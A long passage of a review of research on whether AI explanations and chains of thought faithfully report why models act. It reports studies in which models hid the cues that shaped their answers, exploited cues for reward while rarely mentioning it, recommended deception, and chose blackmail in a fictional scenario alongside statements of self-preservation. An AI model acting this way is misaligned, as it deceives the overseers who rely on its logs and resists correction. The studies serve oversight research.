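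She also compares COMPAS, which needs more than 130 factors, with a model that a learning algorithm produced from data on Broward County, Florida. The two are about equally accurate. The second model predicts an arrest within two years if the person is a man aged 18 to 20, or is aged 21 to 23 with two or three prior offences, or has more than three prior offences. Otherwise it predicts no arrest.

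The short model also leaves less room for data-entry errors. If clerks mistype 1% of the factors, more than half of COMPAS questionnaires will contain at least one error. A judge can also see at a glance that the three rules ignore how serious the current charge is. COMPAS ignores it too, and Rudin suspects that many judges do not know this.

Rudin proposes that regulators ban black boxes for certain high-stakes decisions wherever an equally good interpretable model exists. A weaker alternative would require organisations that introduce a black box to report how accurate interpretable methods are on the same task. She is less impressed by legal duties to explain, which may not require the explanation to be faithful.

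Her case is convincing for the bank. Loan applications are structured data, and a short list of rules would have exposed the use of postcode immediately. The bank should at least find out how much accuracy it would lose by using such a list. Her evidence is thinner for images. She accepts that interpretability is harder to define there, though she reports that researchers have built some forms of it into image models without losing accuracy. Her evidence doesn't cover systems that write text or operate software. Nobody has a short list of rules that can do the work of a language model, so people who run these models have to decide what kind of explanation to attach to a black box and how far to trust it.

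### The defence of post hoc explanations in medicine

*In Defense of Post Hoc Explanations in Medical AI* (Hatherley, Munch and Bjerring, 2026) accepts that post hoc explanations only approximate a black box's reasoning. It argues that they can still improve users' "functional understanding" of the system, make teams of clinicians and AI more accurate, and help clinicians justify their decisions. It also rejects what it calls the "silver bullet" thesis, that the black box problem is a single problem with a single solution.

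The best evidence they cite is a 2024 experiment by Senoner and colleagues in which radiologists looked for lung lesions in chest x-rays with the help of an AI system. The radiologists were 4.7 percentage points more accurate when they also saw saliency maps, which highlight the areas of the image that most influenced the system. With the maps, they were more likely to follow the AI when it was right and to overrule it when it was wrong.

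That result is better than those of most experiments with written reasons, probably because radiologists can inspect the highlighted tissue themselves, much as people caught more errors when they had sources to consult. A map can also help without being very faithful, since it can draw a radiologist's attention to a lesion even if the AI system relied on something else in the image.

Functional understanding depends more on what the surrogate gets right. Hatherley and colleagues describe it partly as the ability to predict how changing a system's input will change its output, and cite a 2021 experiment by Wang and Yin in which explanations improved this ability. In the loan example, someone who believed the log would predict 95% of ordinary decisions correctly but would be wrong every time about the effect of changing income alone. An explanation supports this kind of prediction only if it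 stays accurate when the inputs change, and fidelity on past cases doesn't establish that.

Hatherley and colleagues draw on Páez for the idea that a false representation can still produce understanding, but Páez requires the surrogate to be as faithful as possible and its limitations to be fully disclosed. He compares a good surrogate to a subway map, which distorts distances but must show the right lines, stations and intersections. He also doubts that people can understand a decision just by changing some inputs and watching the output. He thinks real counterfactual reasoning requires some knowledge of how the model works.

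The defence on justification is that clinicians can combine an explanation with other information, such as how reliable the system is, what data its developers trained it on and what they did to avoid bias. Together these may give a clinician good grounds for a decision even if the explanation does not describe the AI's reasoning. Hatherley and colleagues acknowledge a difficulty with this, using the example of a manager who cites lack of money when he turns down a proposal but is really worried about how it would affect his own role. Lack of money is a good reason to refuse, but he would still refuse if the money became available. The applicant who raised her income faced the same problem.

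They answer the worry about over-reliance by noting that human explanations also mislead people, and by suggesting safeguards, such as making users wait 30 seconds or form their own judgement before seeing the AI's recommendation. These safeguards may make clinicians more careful, but even a careful reader of the loan log still could not discover the postcode's role in the decision.

Surrogates are still useful as long as nobody treats their agreement with the black box as proof of a cause. They can predict ordinary decisions and summarise past ones, provided the log describes a pattern rather than a reason. For the loan network, "the system usually refuses applicants with low incomes" would be an accurate entry, but "refused because of low income" would not. A surrogate can also point to a possible cause for an engineer to test, as LIME's explanations did with the snow. Hospitals can reasonably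 keep explanations that measurably improve diagnoses, because diagnostic accuracy is the evidence that they help.

Fidelity alone cannot show why a particular action happened, what an applicant should change, or whether a model discriminates. Answering these questions requires changing the supposed cause and checking whether the action changes, unless the system is built so that its decision must pass through the stated reason. An auditor should also be wary of any surrogate chosen by the company under audit, however closely it matches the company's decisions.

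## Tests that change the input and compare the stated reason

When a language model makes the decision, the rationale layer can be as simple as an instruction to explain it. Researchers can test the explanation by changing the prompt, checking whether the answer changes, and comparing the result with the reason the model gave.

### Planting a cue in the prompt

Turpin and colleagues introduced the best-known version of this test in *Language Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2023). According to Young's *Lie to Me* (2026), they added misleading cues to prompts, for instance by attributing an answer to an authority. The models' answers followed the cues, but their chains of thought did not mention them.

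In a hint test, researchers first ask the model a multiple-choice question and note its answer. They then ask the same question with a cue that points to a different option, such as a sentence reporting that a Stanford professor believes the answer is C. If the model switches to C, they check whether its reasoning acknowledges the cue. The score is

acknowledgement rate = (switches to the cued answer where the reasoning acknowledges the cue) / (all switches to the cued answer)

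Researchers leave out questions on which the model keeps its answer, because nothing suggests that the cue mattered. The test is useful because the researchers added one of the causes themselves, so they know something that a faithful explanation should include.

In *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think*, Chen, Benton and colleagues (2025) applied the test to reasoning models, which developers train to write long chains of thought before they answer. They used six kinds of cue on questions from two standard exams, MMLU and GPQA. According to Young, when a cue changed the model's answer, Claude 3.7 Sonnet acknowledged the cue 25% of the time and DeepSeek-R1 did so 39% of the time. The unfaithful chains of thought were longer than the faithful ones, so length was not a sign of faithfulness. When further training led models to exploit cues for reward, the models mentioned doing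 so in less than 2% of cases.

Young repeated the test in 2026 on 12 reasoning models with published weights. He put 498 questions to each model, once without a cue and once with each of the six cues, a total of 41,832 runs. Claude Sonnet 4 judged the reasoning in 10,276 cases where a model had switched to the cued answer, and found that it acknowledged the cue in 69.7% of them. Rates ranged from 39.7% for ByteDance's Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9% for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale. Model size made little difference, and two models with 32 billion parameters had rates of 56.3% and 81.0%.

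The two experiments are hard to compare, although these figures look much better than the earlier ones. DeepSeek-R1 scored 39% in the first and 74.8% in the second. Young points out that his cues were more explicit, that the model's provider may have updated it, and that his judge accepted a broader range of acknowledgements. An acknowledgement rate therefore depends on the cues and the scoring method as well as the model, so a developer cannot assume it will hold in a different setting.

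The choice of judge alone can change the result considerably. Young also scored the same cases by searching for telltale words, such as "professor", then having a panel of three language models read the texts where the search found nothing.

| Cue | Switched answers | Acknowledged, according to Claude Sonnet 4 | Acknowledged, according to word search and panel |
|---|---|---|---|
| "You chose this answer in an earlier conversation" | 650 | 35.5% | 68.6% |
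| A Stanford professor believes this answer | 2,034 | 53.9% | 97.3% |
| Hidden data labels this as the answer | 1,531 | 69.9% | 60.4% |
| The automatic grader expects this answer | 2,829 | 77.7% | 80.6% |
| Someone obtained the answer key without permission | 3,232 | 79.4% | 88.4% |

The table leaves out the sixth cue, which moved the wrong answer to the top of the list and so added no text for the models to mention. For the professor cue, the two methods differ by 43 percentage points. The word search counted any mention of the professor, while Claude Sonnet 4 judged whether the reasoning depended on the professor's view. So the models probably mentioned the professor nearly every time, but often argued for the answer as if they had worked it out independently. Such a log entry would include the true cause but mislead a reader about how much it mattered. *Measuring Faithfulness Depends on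 How You Measure* (2026), Young's companion paper, adds that the word search on its own gives 74.4% overall, compared with 69.7% and 82.6% for the other two methods on the same texts.

Models least often acknowledged deferring to an expert or to their own earlier answer, and most often acknowledged the grader and the stolen answer key. Young suggests that safety training may have taught them to flag rule-breaking. He also cites a 2025 study by Cornish and Rogers in which DeepSeek-R1 solved logic puzzles and acknowledged 94.6% of harmful hints but fewer than 2% of helpful ones. An organisation that tested its rationale layer only with cues that involve rule-breaking would overestimate how often the layer acknowledges ordinary ones.

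What the log stores matters even more, because a reasoning model produces a chain of thought and then a final answer. A word search found the cue in about 87.5% of the chains of thought but in only about 28.6% of the final answers. For OpenAI's GPT-OSS-120B, the figures were 93.0% and 0.0%. Young describes this as suppression, but the prompt had asked the models to select one answer, so some final answers may have omitted the cue just because they were brief. Either way, a layer that saved only the final answers would have lost most of the evidence that the cue had played a part.

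### What silence about a cue means

Zaman and Srivastava (2025), in *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?*, object that the hint test counts incomplete explanations as unfaithful. Every explanation leaves something out, so one that omits the professor may still be right about the considerations it includes.

They ran the hint test on three small models, and at least 80% of the explanations failed it. They then generated 128 responses to each question and estimated how likely it was that at least one of k responses would mention the cue. If n responses switched to the cued answer and c of these mentioned the cue, the estimate is

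faithful@k = 1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k)

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k responses from n. With the professor cue and 16 responses, Google's Gemma 3 4B reached nearly 0.9, while the other two models stayed below 0.5. With cues hidden in data labels or in marks beside the options, extra responses hardly helped.

Zaman and Srivastava take the rise for the professor cue as a sign that the omissions often resulted from selection. They may be right about what the model can report, but a log normally stores only one response per action. A mention can be likely to appear in at least one of 16 responses even when it is unlikely to appear in any single one. If each response mentioned the cue 13% of the time, at least one of 16 would do so about 90% of the time.

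They also found that a cue can act through the chain of thought without appearing in it. A model nudged towards C might spend its reasoning on facts that favour C, and those facts then lead it to answer C. The reasoning would help cause the answer, and in that sense Zaman and Srivastava are right that omitting the cue does not alone prove an explanation unfaithful. But the explanation would be of limited use to an investigator, who needs to know why the model looked for facts that favour C.

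### Predicting the model's answer to a related case

In *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026) test explanations by how well they help an observer predict what the model will do next. If a model says it diagnosed heart disease because of the patient's age, an observer should be able to predict its answer for a similar patient who is younger.

The model under test first answers a question and explains its answer. A second language model, the predictor, then receives the original question, the answer and a related question, and predicts the first model's answer to the related question. It makes this prediction once without the explanation and once with it. Finally, the first model answers the related question, so the researchers can check both predictions.

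A_without and A_with are the shares of correct predictions in the two conditions. The score is called normalized simulatability gain, or NSG:

NSG = (A_with − A_without) / (1 − A_without)

Suppose the predictor is right in 80% of cases without explanations and 86% with them. It could have gained 20 percentage points and gained 6, so NSG = (0.86 − 0.80) / (1 − 0.80) = 0.30. A score of 1 means the explanations made every prediction correct, 0 means they did not help, and a negative score means they made predictions worse.

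The related questions have to be chosen carefully. Earlier tests often inserted random words or had a language model rewrite the question, which could produce medically impossible patients. Mayne and colleagues instead drew their cases from seven existing datasets on heart disease, diabetes, breast cancer, staff turnover, income, bank marketing and moral dilemmas. In most of the datasets, the related case was another real record that differed from the original in at most two features. They used 1,000 pairs from each dataset and averaged the results over five predictors.

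All 18 models tested, the newest from late 2025, wrote explanations that helped the predictors. The lowest NSG was 11.0%, for the smallest model in Alibaba's Qwen 3 family, and the highest was 36.5%, for Gemma 3 4B. With GPT-5.2's explanations, the predictors' accuracy rose from 72.5% to 82.1%, an NSG of 34.7%. Very small models did worse, but beyond a modest size there was no clear trend, and letting a model reason for longer made little difference.

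This is good evidence that self-explanations contain information about the model's behaviour. It also tests more than a surrogate's fidelity score does, because the explanation has to be accurate for a case the model has not yet answered. NSG comes close to measuring the "functional understanding" that Hatherley and colleagues claim for post hoc explanations.

#### Whether the model knows something special about itself

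Any sensible explanation might help the predictor, whichever model wrote it. To test this, Mayne and colleagues replaced each model's explanation with one from a different family's model that had given the same answer.

| Model family | NSG with its own explanations | NSG with explanations by other families | Difference in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3 | 34.2% | 31.2% | 3.0 |
| Gemma 3 | 35.0% | 33.2% | 1.7 |
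| GPT-5 | 35.9% | 31.7% | 4.3 |
| Claude 4.5 | 30.2% | 28.0% | 2.3 |
| Gemini 3 | 32.9% | 30.2% | 2.7 |

In one case, GPT-5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 both predicted that an employee would soon leave. GPT-5.2 put most weight on how recently she had joined, while Claude cited a combination of low salary, junior position, age and education. The related case described an employee who had served longer and was better educated. All five predictors got each model's answer for this second employee right when they read that model's own explanation, and wrong when they read the other model's.

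The advantage is statistically significant and appears in every family. Mayne and colleagues attribute it to privileged self-knowledge, but it is small, since explanations by other models produced between 88% and 95% of the gain. Most of the benefit therefore comes from what any competent model would say about such a case, much as Nisbett and Wilson argued about people's explanations of their own choices. A layer that had a different model write the reasons would score nearly as well on this test, even though that model had no access to how the decision was made.

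Some of the gain also comes from reducing false alarms. Without an explanation, the predictors often predicted that the answer would change when it did not. Explanations reduced the rate of these errors from 38.8% to 20.4% for Qwen3-32B and from 17.2% to 11.8% for Gemini 3 Flash. The two strongest predictors gained only about 5 percentage points in accuracy, compared with 11 or 12 for the other three. An expert who already knows how a system tends to behave may likewise learn less from its log than these averages suggest.

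#### Explanations that mislead every reader

Mayne and colleagues call an explanation highly misleading if all five predictors make the wrong prediction after reading it. This happened in 5.8% of cases for Gemini 3 Flash, 7.7% for GPT-5.2 and 15.1% for the smallest Qwen model. Some of these cases may simply have been hard to predict, because the definition does not require that the predictors would have been right without the explanation.

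Their main example is a dilemma in which a self-driving car will kill four men if it continues straight ahead or four women if it swerves. GPT-5.2 chose to continue and explained that, since the numbers were equal, it would "follow the principle of not taking active measures". When the researchers swapped the men and the women, it chose to swerve, so the men died in both versions. Following its stated principle would have meant continuing both times. Its choices fit a preference for saving the women, which it had not mentioned. Claude Opus 4.5 behaved similarly on the same question.

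A reader who saw only the first answer would have found nothing wrong with it, because the principle is reasonable and supports the action GPT-5.2 took. The mismatch appeared only because the researchers ran the second version.

Moral dilemmas were the weakest area, with an average NSG of 6.0%, compared with 42.8% for diabetes. For all the Gemma models and the two smallest Qwen models, explanations of moral choices made the predictions worse. In the income task, changes in education and occupation made highly misleading explanations more likely, but changes in race, sex or age did not. The failures in that task therefore look more like trouble describing a complicated judgement than an attempt to hide prejudice.

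#### How far the result reaches

The main results come from questions with two possible answers, where each case fits in one row of a table. An AI agent that edits files or sends emails has many more options, and Mayne and colleagues describe the extension to free text as an open problem. They demonstrate the method on one dataset of ordinary questions, using related cases that a language model generated.

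The observers were also language models, and the score might differ if the observer were a loan officer or a nurse. Real records also share a weakness with the loan log. Correlated features tend to change together, so an explanation that names the wrong feature can still lead to the right prediction.

In *Not All Explanations Simulate Equally*, Hong and Roth (2026) ran a similar test on questions about Wikipedia passages. Three small models answered one question about a passage, and GPT-5 mini predicted their answers to another question about the same passage. Explanations written after the answer raised the rate of exact predictions by 2.8 to 4.5 percentage points, while chains of thought raised it by 18.4 to 24.0 points. Mayne and colleagues found the opposite for the Qwen models, whose short explanations helped more than their chains of thought.

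The tasks probably account for this. A chain of thought about a passage shows how the model reads it, which helps with any other question about the passage. For a medical table, the predictor needs to know which features mattered, and a 135-word explanation states this more clearly than a 722-word chain of thought. In Hong and Roth's experiment, too, much of the benefit extended to predicting other models. Llama 3's chains of thought improved predictions of its own answers by 24.0 points and of the other models' answers by 18.2.

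Hong and Roth also tested a layer that did not rely on the model's own account. It altered the passage to find the sentence that most influenced the answer, then inserted that sentence word for word into a fixed template. The result was clumsy to read, but it improved predictions by 9.9 to 16.9 points, more than the models' own after-the-fact explanations did. When GPT-4o mini rewrote the same evidence as a fluent sentence, the gain fell to between 1.7 and 2.4 points.

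### Asking the model what would change its answer

In a third approach, the model writes the changed input itself. Kalyvas, Filandrianos and colleagues (2026), in *An Empirical Study of Counterfactual Self-Explanations in LLMs*, asked models to classify a text and then edit it as little as possible so that their own answer would change. The edited text, called a counterfactual self-explanation, implies that the original answer depended on the words that were changed. To check this, the researchers gave the edited text back to the model and measured faithfulness as the share of edits that changed the answer.

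Kalyvas and colleagues tested ten models from the Llama 3 and Qwen 2.5 families on two tasks: judging whether a film review was positive or negative, and judging how two sentences were logically related. Each doubling in model size added about 12 percentage points to the share of successful edits. They also measured how close each edit stayed to the original text, and how many of the edited words were in passages that people had marked as evidence for the right answer.

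The simplest of the three prompts compared only requested the edit. The second kept the model's original answer in the same conversation, and it produced the most successful edits in 12 of 20 settings. The third told the model to identify the key reasons for its answer and then change them. Its edits were smaller and matched the human evidence more closely, so they looked like better explanations, but they changed the model's answer less often.

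That result matters for rationale layers because "first state the key reasons for your decision" is the kind of instruction a developer would write for one. Kalyvas and colleagues think the prompt pushed the models towards citing words that look like evidence, whether or not the models' decisions depended on those words. A developer who chose between prompts by asking reviewers which explanations they preferred could easily pick the prompt that produces less faithful explanations.

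Even a successful edit is fairly weak evidence of self-knowledge. Replacing "wonderful" with "dreadful" in a film review would change the answer of almost any competent classifier, so a model can pass using general knowledge of film reviews. A failed edit is more informative because it shows that changing the words the model picked out was not enough to change its decision.

### Whether a changed answer proves anything

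All these tests assume that a changed answer is the effect of a changed input. In *From Plausible to Actionable*, Herrewijnen, Muscato and colleagues (2026) argue that language models behave too inconsistently for this assumption. A model can give different answers and explanations to the same prompt, and can react to trivial changes such as a missing comma. They conclude that existing faithfulness tests are unsuitable for self-explanations, and that researchers should at least stop treating a single run as definitive.

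If a model answers "yes" to a question in 80% of runs, two runs of the identical prompt will disagree 32% of the time (2 × 0.8 × 0.2). A researcher who added an irrelevant sentence to the prompt before the second run might well conclude that the sentence changed the answer, and then mark the explanation as unfaithful for leaving it out.

How much this distorts the published results depends on the test. Young ran each question once without a cue and once with each cue, at the setting that makes answers most repeatable. With his weakest cue, which only reordered the options, the models switched to the wrong answer he had selected in 186 of 5,976 runs. Chance presumably produces no more switches than that, so it cannot explain the thousands that followed the grader cue or the stolen answer key. But only 650 switches followed the "earlier conversation" cue. If as many as 186 of those happened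 by chance, the models were right not to mention the cue in them, and the rate of 35.5% is too low.

Mayne and colleagues measured the effect of randomness directly for two models by running them repeatedly. A predictor that always chose a model's most likely answer would have reached an NSG of only 77.8% for Qwen3-32B and 91.0% for Gemma 3 27B. The actual scores were 35.6% and 34.9%. Randomness therefore accounts for about a third of Qwen's shortfall from 100% and a seventh of Gemma's.

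The objection is thus a good reason to run each version many times, compare how often each answer occurs, and include a harmless edit as a control, but not to stop testing. If a model would have decided differently in one run out of five, an accurate log entry would include that fact, and Mayne and colleagues report that they never saw an explanation that did.

Herrewijnen and colleagues also object that a model may not use the text it is judging. Some models still classify a review as positive after researchers remove every word that expresses an opinion. But they concede that this can count against the explanation as well as the test, because if the stated reason cites those words and the answer stays the same without them, the reason was probably wrong. They would rather judge self-explanations by whether they help people decide and act, but they also hold that nobody can safely act on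 an unfaithful explanation, so faithfulness still has to be tested.

### Why the two main tests leave different impressions

Hint tests have hurt the reputation of self-explanations, while NSG supports what its inventors call a positive case for them. Part of this contrast comes from how the results are presented. An acknowledgement rate of 25% sounds like failure and an NSG of 35% sounds like success, but an NSG of 35% means that about two thirds of the predictor's errors remained.

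The tests also measure different things, so a model can easily do well on one and badly on the other. A hint test adds an influence that should play no part in the decision and credits the explanation only if it acknowledges that influence. NSG varies obviously relevant features, such as a patient's age or an employee's salary, and credits anything in the explanation that improves a prediction.

Suppose a model diagnoses heart disease from chest pain and age, but also follows a note in the file saying that a senior consultant doubts the diagnosis. Its explanations describe the role of chest pain and age correctly but never mention the note. A predictor that reads these explanations will predict the model's diagnoses for other patients well as long as their files contain the same note, so the NSG will be high. The model will score zero on a hint test that adds the note. Both results are correct,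 but a hospital that relied only on the NSG would not detect the consultant's influence.

Mayne and colleagues expect hint tests to lose their value because better models no longer follow the cues. The models Young tested still followed them, in 20% to 45% of runs on average. Hint tests are also closer than NSG to the situation in which people most need a log of reasons, when something has gone wrong and the cause may well be a factor that should have had no influence. NSG better shows whether the log helps people anticipate routine decisions.

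Neither test covers a model with a motive to conceal its reasons, and Mayne and colleagues leave open whether their results would extend to one. *Think Before You Lie* (2026) comes closer to that situation. The researchers gave Gemma 27B dilemmas in which honesty had a drawback, cut off each chain of thought just before it revealed the decision, and asked Gemini 3 Flash to predict whether the model would recommend honesty or deception. Gemini correctly identified about 97% of the chains that ended in honesty but only about 53% of those that ended in deception. The sample was split evenly between the two kinds, so about a third of the chains that Gemini judged honest ended in deception.

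## Tests that change the written reasoning before the action

A language model's chain of thought becomes part of the input to its action, so it can be one of the action's causes. Hint tests don't edit the reasoning. Researchers test whether the action depends on the reasoning by keeping the prompt the same, changing the reasoning, and checking whether the action changes.

Suppose the bank now uses a language model, which writes, "Income is £30,000 and repayments are £18,000 a year, so the applicant cannot afford the loan." An engineer changes £30,000 to £90,000 in the reasoning, but not in the application, and lets the model finish. If the model approves the loan, its decision depended on what it had written. A refusal is harder to interpret, because the model may have taken the income from the application or corrected the altered figure, or it may be that it would have refused anyway because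 of the postcode.

### The original tests

Most later work follows the form that Lanham, Chen and colleagues (2023) gave these tests in *Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*. They collected 100 chains of thought from a 175-billion-parameter model for each question in eight multiple-choice tasks, and altered the chains in four ways.

One test cut each chain of reasoning short after each sentence in turn and asked for an answer immediately, to find out whether the model had settled on its answer before it finished reasoning. A second test had another model put a mistake into one sentence, then let the original model continue from there. A third replaced the whole chain with dots to check whether the model only needed the extra computation that a longer text allows. The fourth reworded the beginning of the chain, in case the model had hidden useful information in its choice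 of words.

In one question, 30% of a fictional people own a television and 24% of those owners have at least four, so the correct answer for the share of the people with at least four is 7.2%. The researchers changed 24% to 20% in the model's reasoning. The model continued from the altered figure and got 6%, which was not an option, then chose 4.67%. The correct option, 7.2%, was slightly closer to 6% than 4.67% was, so the planted mistake influenced the answer.

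Lanham and colleagues summarised the first two tests with a score called area over the curve (AOC). It is roughly the share of answers that differ from the original, averaged over every point where the researchers cut or altered the chain. A score of 0 means the edits never changed the answer.

| Task | Accuracy without reasoning | Accuracy with reasoning | AOC when cut short | AOC with a mistake |
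|---|---|---|---|---|
| Algebra problems (AQuA) | 28% | 43% | 0.44 | 0.52 |
| Logic problems (LogiQA) | 42% | 43% | 0.26 | 0.31 |
| Exam questions (MMLU) | 68% | 71% | 0.12 | 0.21 |
| Text completion (HellaSwag) | 71% | 66% | 0.12 | 0.23 |
| Easy school science (ARC) | 96% | 96% | 0.02 | 0.07 |

The reasoning changed the model's answer on more than 60% of the algebra problems but on fewer than 10% of the easy science questions. Dots in place of the reasoning did not improve accuracy on any task, and rewording the reasoning made little difference, so neither extra computation nor information hidden in the wording explained the benefit of reasoning. *Investigating Faithfulness in Large Audio Language Models* (2025) applied the same four tests to two models that answer questions about audio, and found that the models' answers depended heavily on the written reasoning.

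Lanham and colleagues call reasoning post hoc if the model's answer was in effect fixed before it wrote the reasoning, even though the reasoning appears before the answer. They had no separate way to observe how the model reached its answers, so they could not confirm that any of the reasoning was faithful.

### What an unchanged answer means

Khanzadeh (2026), in *Project Ariadne*, applied the mistake test to an AI agent based on GPT-4o. A second model rewrites one step of the agent's reasoning so that it contradicts the original, for example by denying a premise or reversing cause and effect. The agent then writes the remaining steps again and gives a new answer. In the reported experiments, the edit always inverted the logic of the first step. Claude 3.7 Sonnet judged how similar the new answer a* was in meaning to the original answer a, on a scale from 0 to 1, and the score is

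φ = 1 − S(a, a*)

where S is the similarity. A φ near 0 means that contradicting the step made almost no difference. Khanzadeh counts a violation when the similarity is above a set threshold and the edit was strong enough that the answer should have changed, but gives no value for either threshold.

In one case, the agent had to start from the premise that humans are not causing climate change. Its final answer about global warming barely changed (similarity 0.97). Khanzadeh concludes that the agent used the reasoning to justify an answer it already had.

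The sample behind the general claim is unclear. Khanzadeh describes a set of 500 questions, but the results refer to 30 reasoning traces with a violation rate of 76.7%, which would be 23 of the 30. The rates by subject are 92% for general knowledge, 96% for science and 20% for mathematics. The smallest samples that could round to these rates are 12, 23 and 5 traces, or 40 in total, so the rates cannot all come from the same 30.

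The similarity score cannot support the conclusion about justification either, because it compares only the answers. Khanzadeh reports that agents often identified the contradiction in a later step and returned to their original position. An agent that writes "the first premise is wrong, since the evidence points to human emissions" has used its reasoning to reach the answer, and its log would be quite informative. It would still get a φ near 0, just like an agent that ignored its reasoning. The 0.97 case does show that the answer barely changed when its original first premise was removed, which is unsurprising for a fact that must have appeared many times in the model's training data.

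Average similarity for mathematics was only 0.67, which Khanzadeh takes as a sign that answers depended on the reasoning. But Khanzadeh does not report how similar the answers from unedited reruns were, so some of the difference may be ordinary variation between runs.

Reasoning models are good at recovering from planted errors. Von Recum, Girrbach and Akata (2026), in *Are Reasoning LLMs Robust to Interventions on Their Chain-of-Thought?*, took problems that nine such models had all solved and disrupted the models' reasoning in seven ways, such as inserting random characters, a paragraph from Wikipedia or an invented mathematical fact. In most cases the models still reached the correct answer nearly every time, often after short expressions of doubt such as "wait". Some disruptions made the reasoning more than three times as long, which suggests that what the models had already written affected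 how they continued.

To learn more from an unchanged answer, researchers have to read what the model wrote after the edit. *Measuring the Faithfulness of Thinking Drafts in Large Reasoning Models* (2025) records whether a model explicitly corrects a misleading step or follows it. Han, Lee and Do (2026), in *RFEval*, included this distinction in a formal score. They started each model's reasoning with a flawed argument for an answer it would not normally give. If o is the normal output and o′ the output after the flawed argument, the model's reasoning counts as faithful when

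χ(o) = 1 and χ(o′) = 1 and κ(o, o′) = 1

χ is 1 if the output supports the same position throughout, or openly identifies a flaw before it changes position. κ is 1 if the flawed argument changed the position that the reasoning or the answer supports.

Across 12 models with published weights and seven kinds of task, 49.7% of cases failed. In the most common failure, the model switched to a different position after the flawed argument without explaining why. Han and colleagues call this a silent correction when it fixes an error. A log that contained one would argue for one decision and then record another.

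The failure rate somewhat overstates how often logs are unfaithful. If a model openly rejects the flawed argument and returns to its original reasoning and answer, o and o′ do not differ, so κ is 0 and the case counts as unfaithful, even though an investigator would have no complaint about the log.

### When the action follows the edit

Hao, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Reasoning Traces Shape Outputs but Models Won't Say So*, tested questions with no single correct answer, where a model has less reason to reject an edit. They asked three reasoning models for lists, such as the five greatest scientists of the 20th century. For each of the 50 questions, one item nearly always appeared in the answer, such as Einstein in the list of scientists. The researchers planted an instruction in the model's reasoning to leave this item out, with either a plausible reason or an extreme one, such as hatred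 of humans. They then asked the model why it had not mentioned the item, and counted how often it gave the planted reason as its own.

| Model | Kept the item: no edit | Kept the item: plausible reason | Kept the item: extreme reason | Disclosed the plausible reason | Disclosed the extreme reason |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | 99.7% | 43.6% | 26.4% | 35.3% | 5.1% |
| Qwen3-235B | 99.8% | 7.1% | 8.1% | 70.9% | 17.9% |
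| Qwen3-8B | 99.6% | 13.9% | 7.8% | 14.2% | 1.0% |

The written reasoning strongly affected the lists, but in their later explanations the models usually left it out and gave other reasons, such as wanting to include a range of fields. The true disclosure rates are probably somewhat higher, because the researchers also questioned models that had kept the item. If all of DeepSeek-R1's disclosures came from runs where it dropped the item, it disclosed the plausible reason in about 63% of those runs, but the extreme one in only 7%.

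This is another reason for an organisation to keep the original reasoning, and not only an explanation that the model gives afterwards.

Macar, Bogdan and colleagues (2025), in *Thought Branches*, found that tests using handwritten edits can also underestimate how much reasoning matters. They studied a fictional scenario in which models sometimes blackmail someone, and inserted sentences expressing doubt or ethical concerns into the models' reasoning. Sentences written by people, or copied from another chain of thought, had little effect on how often the models chose blackmail. The researchers then had each model generate many continuations from the same point and picked those with the desired meaning. These sentences had much larger effects, and some eliminated blackmail. Macar and colleagues think that models often ignore or overwrite text that does not fit what they were writing. Hao and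 colleagues' planted sentences worked anyway, perhaps because they were direct instructions.

Models also tend to repeat an idea after someone deletes it. Macar and colleagues therefore regenerated the text until the idea no longer appeared, then measured how much the distribution of outcomes had changed. Removing statements of self-preservation, such as "My survival takes precedence over other ethical considerations", hardly changed it (a divergence of about 0.001 to 0.003, where 0 means no change). Removing sentences that set out a plan had a greater effect. The models would have chosen blackmail about as often without the self-preservation statements, even though someone reading the log would naturally take self-preservation as the motive.

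The effect of disrupting a step also depends on its position. Von Recum and colleagues found that disruptions did more damage early in the reasoning, and *Mechanistic Evidence for Faithfulness Decay in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2026) corrupts individual steps to find where they influence the answer most.

An edit test can also miss an earlier cause, because a cue can act through reasoning that never mentions it, as Zaman and Srivastava found. Macar and colleagues took 40 chains of thought in which a model had followed a hint without mentioning it. They put growing portions of each chain into a prompt without the hint and let the model finish. The more of the chain they included, the more often the model gave the hinted answer. The hint had influenced many small choices in the reasoning, such as which facts to recall and whether to reconsider. Models wrote "Wait" 30% less often when they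 had a hint.

At the bank, an unfavourable postcode might lead the model to emphasise the applicant's income and leave out her savings. If an engineer then edited the income figure in the written reasoning, the decision would change, so the logged reason would pass the test even though the model had selected grounds for refusal because of the postcode.

### Systems that must decide from the stated reason

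A developer can also build a system so that its decision has to pass through the stated reason. A select-then-predict model does this with two parts. A selector s reads the whole input x and picks out a few words, and a predictor f sees only those words and makes the decision:

decision = f(s(x))

The selected words are an extractive rationale, which Gurrapu and colleagues illustrate with 2016 work by Lei and colleagues. A concept bottleneck model has the same structure, but its first part turns the input into scores for concepts that people have named, such as "steady job" or "income covers repayments". The second part decides from these scores alone. An engineer can correct a score by hand and see what the decision would have been.

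Both designs guarantee that the final step depends on the stated reason, but that reason can still carry hidden information. In a select-then-predict model, the selector's input includes the postcode. The selector could learn to pass on the line about income when the postcode is unfavourable and the line about employment otherwise, and the predictor could learn to output a refusal whenever it receives an income line. The log would show "Income: £31,000" beside the refusal. The refusal would depend on that line, but the postcode would have determined which line the selector passed on, and therefore the outcome.

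Concept scores can leak in a less visible way. In this invented example, a score below 0.5 means that income does not cover the repayments:

| Postcode | Score for "income covers repayments" | Log entry | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Favourable | 0.20 | Income does not cover repayments | Approved |
| Unfavourable | 0.10 | Income does not cover repayments | Refused |

The two applicants have the same log entry but different decisions because the second part of the model has learned to use the difference between 0.10 and 0.20. Rounding every score to 0 or 1 before the decision removes this leak, but others are still possible. Ten yes-or-no concepts allow 1,024 combinations, and training could turn a concept that seldom matters, such as "mentions a car", into a code for the postcode. To find such a code, an engineer can change only the postcode and see whether any concept changes. Comparing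 the concepts with what people find in the same applications would also help.

With ordinary chain of thought, the model can still read the application when it decides. A developer could prevent this by giving only the reasoning to a second model and letting that model decide, but the wording might still carry information beyond its plain meaning. Lanham and colleagues tested for such hidden information in 2023 by rewording the reasoning, and found no sign of it. Von Recum and colleagues found that rewording did reduce accuracy in more recent models, but they link the loss to the removal of expressions of doubt. The test also assumes that rewording preserves the meaning.

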